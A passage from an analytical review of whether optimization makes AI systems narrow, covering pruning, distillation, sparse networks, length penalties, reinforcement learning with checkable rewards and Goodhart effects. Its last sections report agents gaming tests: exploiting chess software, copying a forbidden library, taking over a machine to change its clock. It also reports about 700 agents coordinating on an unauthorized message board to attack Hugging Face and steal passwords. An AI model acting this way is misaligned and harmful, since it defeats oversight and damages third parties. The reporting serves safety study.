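The square root makes this penalty very different from weight decay. A neuron whose weights have a combined size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty, but only 0.01 to the sum of squares used in weight decay. The pressure on a neuron therefore doesn't fade as the neuron shrinks, and training keeps a neuron only if it lowers the task loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds. This is very close to the penalty on resources in the earlier translation example, but applied to neurons instead of abilities.

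After 10,000 more training steps on the wanted skill with this penalty, the networks tolerated much heavier pruning, and Michaud and colleagues couldn't recover the other skill at any level of pruning. This is good evidence for Drexler's view, because the penalty and the training on one task together removed an unrelated ability instead of just hiding it. However, the networks were tiny, and there was little reason for the two skills to share parts of the network.

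The results for language models are harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with a billion parameters and retrained it to predict Python code. For a given size and accuracy, this took less data than training a new model or distilling one. But after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the model apparently had no separate group of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues showed that developers can make a smaller Python model this way, but they didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so it's unclear whether those models were also narrower.

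### Copying behavior into a fresh network

In distillation, developers train one network (the student) to output the same probabilities as a finished network (the teacher) on a large number of inputs. If the teacher gives "contract" 70 percent and "agreement" 20 percent, the student learns both figures, which are more informative than the single correct word.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a network has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. They trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on text in both languages nearly matched those of the English-only model, so an outside tester would have found both models equally bad at Korean.

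The difference appeared when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, which the formerly bilingual model learned much faster. They also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and this student learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities.

Developers don't usually have a perfect English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore took the bilingual model, suppressed its Korean with existing methods, and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The distilled models were far more resistant to relearning Korean than the suppressed models, and some were nearly as resistant as a model never trained on Korean.

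Suppose a company makes a translation service by fine-tuning a general model. Even if the service gives useless answers to questions about driving routes, it may still have the underlying ability to plan routes, and a small amount of further training could bring that ability back. Distilling the service into a fresh network would be a better way to remove it.

A full distillation takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed network only partly before repairing it:

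starting weights of the student = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The student is the suppressed network when α = 0 and a newly initialized one when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α made the removal more robust but required more computation for the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

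The method worked less well on a general model with 2 billion parameters, where the unwanted knowledge was relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It made relearning that knowledge harder, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88 percent on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text.

In all these experiments, the researchers had to choose which ability to remove and suppress it in the teacher first. Drexler hopes for a pressure that also removes abilities nobody has thought of. A student trained to copy a teacher only on translation would get no examples of route planning and might well not learn it, but neither Lee's group nor Michaud's tested this. The student would still learn a fair amount of geography, because the texts people translate include travel guides.

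### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) capped the number of connections inside a network during training, rather than penalizing each connection. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

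Gao and colleagues studied networks that had learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The part for quotation marks used only nine connections.

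One circuit computed how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the network did close brackets wrongly when given one. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability.

The cap kept the parts of these models that handle different tasks more separate, which would make it easier to remove one ability without harming another. It didn't make the models specialists, since they were still trained to predict every kind of Python code.

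Sparse models, which have very few connections, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever approach ordinary efficiency. Drexler's vehicles are efficient because they have no unneeded parts, but sparse networks are less efficient than dense ones, so a company that only wanted to save money would choose a dense network.

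### Penalizing each token of reasoning

For models that reason in writing, developers can penalize run-time computation simply by counting tokens. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models on mathematics with this reward:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − α × f(length); reward for a wrong answer = 0

The function f runs from 0 to 1 and compares an answer's length with that of other correct answers to the same question, so hard questions can still have long answers. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. One a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71. A long correct answer always earns more than a short wrong one.

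With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on school-level problems, with similar accuracy. On harder problems, it used 30 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by about 1 percent. On a competition for strong high-school students, it used 16 percent fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

A cruder penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters that earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points for every token. On a standard set of school problems, its answers shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. Training still raised the average reward, because the shorter answers added 0.245 points and the lower accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

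The design of the penalty and the quality of the training both matter. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens, which is about the simplest penalty possible. They attributed earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimization and fixed several problems in the training method. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly penalized the steps that did little to make the correct answer more probable. They compared their method, SWAP, with L1-Exact, an earlier method that trains a model to keep to a token budget.

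| Method | Parameters | Average tokens per answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | 1 billion | 78 → 29 | 53.9 → 35.6 |
| L1-Exact | 7 billion | 8,283 → 3,256 | 64.2 → 59.0 |
| SWAP | 7 billion | 8,283 → 4,072 | 64.2 → 66.8 |
| DLER | 7 billion | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0 → 69.7 |

(The last three methods started from the same model, but DLER's averages come from a different set of mathematics tests.)

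The good results support Drexler, because a large part of what these models wrote was surplus and stronger optimization removed it. Some of the surplus looks like run-time search. In the DLER experiment, words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Backtrack" appeared 207 times in an average answer to the competition problems before training and 51 times after. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on run-time computation to reduce search. The drop is only a rough sign that it does, because a model can also compare options without writing anything down.

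Longer reasoning can still help, though. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained several small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. One model solved 24.7 percent of competition problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer and 19.5 percent with over 12,000. But when they took the most common of many answers to each problem, accuracy kept improving with length. A service that takes a vote among its own drafts may therefore be less accurate if its developers optimize for the accuracy of a single answer.

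All these tests concerned mathematics or programming, and none measured whether the models had lost abilities outside their training. There is little reason to think they had, because a penalty on tokens discourages a model from using an ability when it doesn't help, but doesn't penalize keeping that ability in the weights.

### Drexler's proposal of 2015

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already combined distillation and specialization in one plan. (MDL stands for "minimum description length".) He assumed a difficult situation in which developers have opaque AI systems that can improve other AI systems, and nobody knows how to make a powerful agent safe. His plan has four steps:

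1. An AI system rewrites itself, or another system, to be as short as possible while still passing tests of its ability to learn.
2. Developers teach copies of this nearly empty learner one specialty each, using material they have checked.
3. A second round of distillation shrinks each specialist again, weighing resources against performance on its own tasks. This can also remove its ability to learn.
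4. Each specialist starts every job from the same fixed state.

The "learning kernel" of his 2019 report is a version of the first step. His distillation differs from Lee's because it is a search for the shortest system that passes certain tests. In Lee's, a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs and may be just as large as the teacher.

Drexler's proposal and Lee and colleagues' method can both remove something from a network without anyone first locating it. Drexler expected distillation to remove hidden plans even from systems nobody can interpret, because "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Lee and colleagues' results fit this well. Nobody located Korean in the teacher's weights, and a new student network built without Korean examples to imitate didn't acquire much of it. Their experiments also support Drexler's preference for starting with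 an empty system and controlling what goes in, since the models that never saw the unwanted material were the standard for every other method.

The odd-or-even experiment is relevant to the second step. Teaching a specialist only its final task might fail, but Drexler's plan already includes general lessons in how to learn before the specialized ones, and a developer could add the simpler parts of the task. The penalty on neurons is the closest thing to a test of the third step. It worked in small networks, but nobody has tested it as a way to remove abilities from a language model.

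Michaud and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of that step depends on how a general model works. If the model is a large collection of separate mechanisms for separate tasks, developers should be able to transfer the ones they need into a competent specialist. If its ability comes from a single algorithm, as Yudkowsky's "core structure" would suggest, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. A single algorithm would suit Drexler's first step, which deliberately keeps general learning ability, but it would be a problem for his third, where the specialist has to lose that ability and stay excellent at its job.

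Drexler didn't claim these steps were enough. He largely repeated his 2019 warning about connecting harmless components, and noted that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning about means and ends. An engineering specialist would therefore need some of the machinery that makes planners worrying, and distillation for engineering could not remove it.

### Who would pay for a specialist

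Drexler's 2015 plan relies on developers choosing to narrow their systems for safety, but his vehicle examples suggest that competition for efficiency would lead them to do so anyway.

The earlier invented example compared a dedicated translator with a shared general model. Now suppose that a company can also prune the general model into a translator for an extra 4, which reduces the running cost from 2 to 1 per million words. For w million words, the totals are:

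- dedicated translator: 10 + w
- general model: 2 + 2w
- pruned general model: 6 + w

The pruned model is always cheaper than the one built from scratch, and above 4 million words it is also cheaper than the general model. If real prices work roughly this way, heavy users will buy specialists made from general models. These specialists may keep some of the original models' abilities, and perhaps their dispositions too.

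This fits how Michaud and colleagues describe practice in 2025. They write that the most competent systems in any particular field were general ones, and that developers who wanted a model for one field usually fine-tuned a general model, with notable exceptions. This is fairly weak evidence about the market, because it is a remark in the introduction to a paper on neural networks rather than a count of the models firms use. But it agrees with the translation competitions, where general language models now do much of the translation.

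Running costs matter to firms. Arora and Zanette note that even a large technology company could lose money by matching a competitor's reasoning model if each answer takes too much computing. Lee and colleagues describe distillation as standard practice among language model developers, partly for this reason. But a company can use both methods to make a general model cheaper for all its customers. If a length penalty halved the general model's running cost in the example, its total would fall to 2 + w, and the pruned translator would never be worth buying. Halving is a reasonable assumption, since DLER reduced the average time for a competition problem from 93 seconds to 24.

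Competition therefore pushes providers to save computing, as Drexler assumed, but the provider of a general model weighs those savings against everything its customers want. Route planning is off-task for a company that only translates contracts, but another customer pays for it. General models therefore become smaller and produce less text, but providers face little pressure to make them narrow. A developer who wants a narrow service for safety may be able to build one with the methods above, but will often have to pay more for it.

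## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Developers of general models optimize very hard for bounded tasks to make the models more capable rather than narrower. They give a language model a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, and a program compares its final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. The attempt gets a score that nothing later can change. The range of cases is also much narrower than in next-token prediction, so this training is a better test of Drexler's claim.

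### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far learned only to predict text, and trained it into a model called R1-Zero. They repeated the following steps 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
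2. A program scores each solution for a correct answer and for the requested layout, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
3. The software compares each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. Gradient descent makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the group-relative advantage:

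advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every solution has the right layout. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so training reinforces none of them.

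Because of this last case, the method can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a correct solution only about 1.6 percent of the time.

DeepSeek also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. The researchers didn't use another neural network to judge solutions to these problems, because a strongly optimized model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. This limits the method to tasks with reliable checks. Translation has no single right answer, so the results below apply to it only indirectly.

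### Longer reasoning in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its solutions also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, and the model increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternatives. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, but the reward depended only on the answer and the layout.

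This is good evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' view, because training on a score for final answers greatly increased something that looks like run-time search. The search is also visible in the text the model writes.

However, R1-Zero's reward did not penalize computation. DeepSeek limited each solution to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped when it did. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a sign that models learn different forms of reflection at particular stages, but the higher limit could explain part of it. The earlier experiments showed that length penalties can remove much of this kind of writing with little loss of accuracy. R1-Zero therefore shows what optimization does when there is almost no pressure to save run-time computation,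 which isn't the case Drexler had in mind.

The reward also didn't depend on the style of the reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. It was also poor at following general instructions, scoring 46.6 percent on a test of formatting requests, compared with 83.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the later version that also received general training. The low score doesn't show that reinforcement learning removed an ability, since a model trained only to predict text may never have followed such requests well.

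### Transfer from mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a general model of 14 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics alone, using about 47,000 problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another by imitation, fine-tuning it on correct solutions written by a stronger model. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

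| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every result in the table, including programming, which was not in the training data. The imitating copy learned nearly as much competition mathematics but became much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields, but models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred them better than models trained by imitation.

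Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. The model scored 42.6 percent on graduate-level science, so its 10.7 on planning probably has some cause other than an inability to plan. The model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form, which both kinds of training would help with. The planning score affects the overall measure of transfer, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511 percent, nearly nine tenths of the total relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The programming result is more convincing because the starting score was reasonable and the copy trained by imitation got worse.

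The two methods also changed the model to very different degrees. Huan and colleagues asked each trained copy for a resignation email and compared its choice of tokens with the original model's ranking of them. Only 14 tokens had changed rank in the reinforcement-learned copy's email, compared with 158 in the imitation-trained copy's response, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts solutions the model wrote itself, while imitation trains it to write like another model.

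Drexler's reasoning about prices fits the reinforcement-learned copy, whose reward didn't penalize unrelated abilities. It fits the imitating copy less well, because that copy's scores fell even though its training objective didn't penalize those abilities either. A training method can therefore reduce off-task ability by accident, without any pressure for efficiency. The ability may not even be truly lost, since Lee and colleagues' suppressed model quickly relearned Korean.

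### One attempt or many

The strongest evidence that this training constrains a model comes from letting it try each problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n solutions, count the number c that are correct, and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct one:

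pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 solutions are correct, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of those choices include no correct solution. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 95 percent of the time and never solves the second, so its average pass@1 rises from 5 to 47.5 percent. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model averages 96 percent and the trained model 50, and the base model is ahead from 14 attempts on.

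Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The next table shows the percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved at different points in its training on mathematics.

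| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps added 16 points of single-attempt accuracy on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points.

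Yue and colleagues also found that a base model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. DeepSeek-R1 had supplied solutions that the base model would hardly ever have found.

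Pass@256 helps the model a lot because it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, as if a perfect checker had picked the solution. Picking one solution out of 256 takes 8 bits of selection. Someone who uses a mathematics service without knowing the answer has no such checker. Reinforcement learning puts some of that selection into the parameters, so the model usually gives a good solution at the first attempt. Jones measured this trade-off between training and run-time search in Hex. Getting a good solution at the first attempt is very useful to a customer, even if the model can't solve any new problems.

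The narrowing also differs from what Drexler hoped for. Training rewarded successful individual attempts and gave no credit for variety in approaches, so optimization reduced that variety. This agrees with his general principle, but the variety had helped the base model solve mathematics problems, which was the assigned task. The model became more predictable but no less capable at unrelated tasks.

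### A base model that already backtracked

Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to hard problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. On a set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one valid chain for 23.

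In one of the printed solutions, the base model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. Its first equation gives a negative number of people, and its second attempt ends in the false statement that 900 equals 1,924. It recognizes both errors, and its third attempt gives the correct answer, 73. So this model checked its work and started again without any reinforcement learning.

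But the third attempt uses 1,924 where the sum should be 2,024 and 805 where it should be 905, and the two errors happen to cancel. Yue and colleagues present the solution as correct. This doesn't overturn their result, since the programming tests show the same pattern and are very hard to pass by luck. But it suggests that "the base model can already solve this" sometimes means that one attempt in hundreds reached the right answer by luck.

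### Whether longer training adds new solutions

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model could eventually surpass its base model with much more training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that it can. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On this account, early training mostly strengthens solutions that already work, which may reduce the range of problems the model can solve. Prolonged training encourages the model to explore, which widens that range again.

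*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during ordinary training and suggests that gains and losses happen at the same time. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, a larger number became unsolvable, so the gains did not show in the total. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, and it suggests a simple remedy, which is to stop training on problems the model has already mastered.

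*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates better reasoning from better formatting. About 86 percent of the total strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, and formatting changed first. When the researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy scored without regard to formatting rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also found that the training mainly raised the probability of successful solutions the base model could already produce.

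How much training it takes to extend a model's reasoning depends on the kind of problem. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial logic problems and varied the depth of the proofs. The number of steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy followed

training steps ∝ depth^γ

with γ between 1.05 in the simplest logic and 2.60 in the most expressive. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training in the first case and six times as much in the second. This is expensive but far from hopeless. If the model had to stumble on each longer proof by chance, the required training would presumably multiply with every extra step.

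### Combining old skills

Training could help a model solve problems that were practically out of its reach by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a problem needs ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so all 256 of a batch of 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it solves the whole problem 35 percent of the time.

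The experiments support this only partly, because a model also has to learn to connect the steps. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69 percent, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that training improved a model's results by 36.6 percent on single competition problems but by only 9.1 percent on pairs of linked problems.

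Training directly on combined problems works better than training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 10 to 29 points higher than after training on the original single problems, depending on model size. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on the skills alone may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

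*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the form of a model's solutions when it had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The expression (10 + 2) × (4 − 3) is balanced, with two numbers on each side, while 10 − (2 × (4 − 3)) nests one operation inside another on the right. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had seen in training and arrange them in forms it had never practiced, so it was reusing parts of old solutions. It learned the balanced forms first and remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right.

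It is unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined before. *Select and Improve* (2026) says Yuan and colleagues showed that it can, as long as the model already has the separate skills, but reports a different result of its own with chains of algebra problems. If fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The results may differ because the starting models combined the skills by chance at different rates, since a group of attempts that all fail provides nothing to reinforce.

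### Built or selected

All of these models had learned to predict a vast range of text before they received any rewards, so it is hard to tell what the rewards created. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its starting model had been exposed to a large amount of written reasoning in mathematics and programming, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select and improve the good ones. The model therefore had examples of checking and backtracking to copy long before R1-Zero's training began.

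*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested how much four such habits matter: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. Models that already tended to do these things improved much more under reinforcement learning than models that didn't. Models that lacked the habits also improved considerably if the researchers first fine-tuned them on a small amount of material that displayed these habits. They conclude that the habits are a cause of the improvement and not just a sign of a better model.

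On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly selected general habits that the base model had already learned from prediction. It made those habits far more frequent and reliable. Under favorable conditions, it also built something new by joining them into longer chains than the base model could manage. Hubinger and colleagues can fairly say that a bounded score favored general problem-solving methods, but the results don't show that it would have produced those methods in an untrained system.

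That experiment would be very hard to run with language. Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning for games such as Go often starts from scratch, but that an untrained language model would almost never earn a reward because it can write so many different sequences of tokens. Developers therefore have to start with a model that already knows a good deal.

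## When the objective leaves costs out

A program that checks only the final answer does not score anything else a model does along the way. This matters little in mathematics, where a bad step harms nobody, but much more for a service that can assign staff, run software or send messages. That is why Drexler's claim requires a penalty on off-task effects. Without that penalty, the best-scoring system uses up anything the objective omits if doing so raises the score even slightly.

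### Ten hours of staff time

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about incomplete objectives. In their model, people value several goods and always prefer more of each, but the goods compete for limited resources. The objective includes only some of these goods, and a system changes the world step by step to raise its score as far as it can.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a clinic's scheduling service divides 10 staff hours a day between new appointments and follow-up calls to earlier patients. Its score depends only on x, the hours of appointments. The clinic also values y, the hours of calls, and each doubling of either adds 1 to the total:

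value = log₂ x + log₂ y, where x + y ≤ 10

| Appointments (hours) | Calls (hours) | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 8 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −3.32 |

The score rises with every row. The value also rises at first, so early results would please the clinic. But the value peaks at an even split and returns to its starting level when appointments reach 8 hours. The last row has only 1 percent more appointments than the row above it, but its value is 3.3 points lower.

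The outcome depends largely on how far the uncounted good can fall. If a rule guarantees 3 hours of calls, optimization stops at 7 hours of appointments, with a value of 4.39, and the clinic is better off than at the start. With a 2-hour minimum it breaks even, and with a lower one it ends up worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the general condition exactly. For every level of value u, the possible states of the world worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. This usually holds because of diminishing returns, as in the clinic. When it holds, fully optimizing any incomplete objective leads to a value at or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an uncounted good can fall far enough.

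"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but whose objective includes only two of these. Total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two were included.

None of this requires a learned optimizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the system as a black box that raises its score. A manager who looked only at the number of appointments, and moved a few minutes a day from calls to appointments, would get the same result. Penalizing the service's own computing wouldn't help, because the hours it takes up are the nurses' hours.

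A narrow range of effects is valuable because it limits how far the goods left out of an objective can fall. A translator that only returns a text can do little harm to most of the things people value, whatever its objective omits. External restrictions on what a system can reach also limit the harm, for as long as they hold.

### More selection, worse winners

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply recent mathematical work on it to AI training. They compare the score with the developer's real goal and call the difference the discrepancy:

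discrepancy = score − goal

The effect of strong optimization seems to depend on whether the goal or the discrepancy has more extreme values. If the goal does, more optimization keeps helping ("benign Goodhart"). As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless ("weak Goodhart") and eventually harmful ("strong Goodhart").

An invented example shows the harmful case. Suppose the true quality of candidate systems is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a test measures it perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 is worthless but triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score. A developer who picks the best scorer of 8 candidates (3 bits) gets an average quality of 8.8. With 1,024 candidates (10 bits), the developer picks a worthless one 64 percent of the time, and the average drops to 3.6. With 8,192 candidates (13 bits), the average is practically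 zero.

A developer who had tested only 8 candidates at a time would probably never have seen the bug. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can calculate where the score and the real goal will diverge, because nobody can write down the real goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled way to limit optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's size.

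Maier and colleagues argue convincingly that the breaking point is not known in advance. Their claim that the harmful regime is a plausible default is less secure. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and they extend the proofs by arguing that a general-purpose system's score leaves many things unconstrained. A bounded service has few ways to affect the world, so its score leaves fewer things unconstrained.

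Their advice is nearly the opposite of Drexler's. He recommends putting the missing costs into the objective and then optimizing hard. Either approach would work in the clinic. Someone could stop the service at 5 hours of appointments, or weight the calls in the objective so that 5 hours scores best. But both require someone to know that the calls matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on limiting optimization power, although the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze are restricting the system's side effects and letting people revise its objective.

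### Models that game their tests

About a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to raise its score by circling endlessly and collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. Once the models had inferred that the opponent was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

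OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of behavior during training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behavior. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there, and training rewarded that too.

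Both tasks were bounded and had checkable results, and neither score included a penalty for breaking into something. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that such out-of-scope probing became more common over a training run. This bears more directly on Drexler's claim than the chess example does, because it shows the effect of optimization itself, with more training producing more off-task effects when they weren't penalized.

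OpenAI adds that most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites, and that people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. A developer therefore can't simply penalize every unexpected method.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

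### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release. Each agent, a copy of a model working with software tools, had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

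*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents ran their own code on its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

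Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

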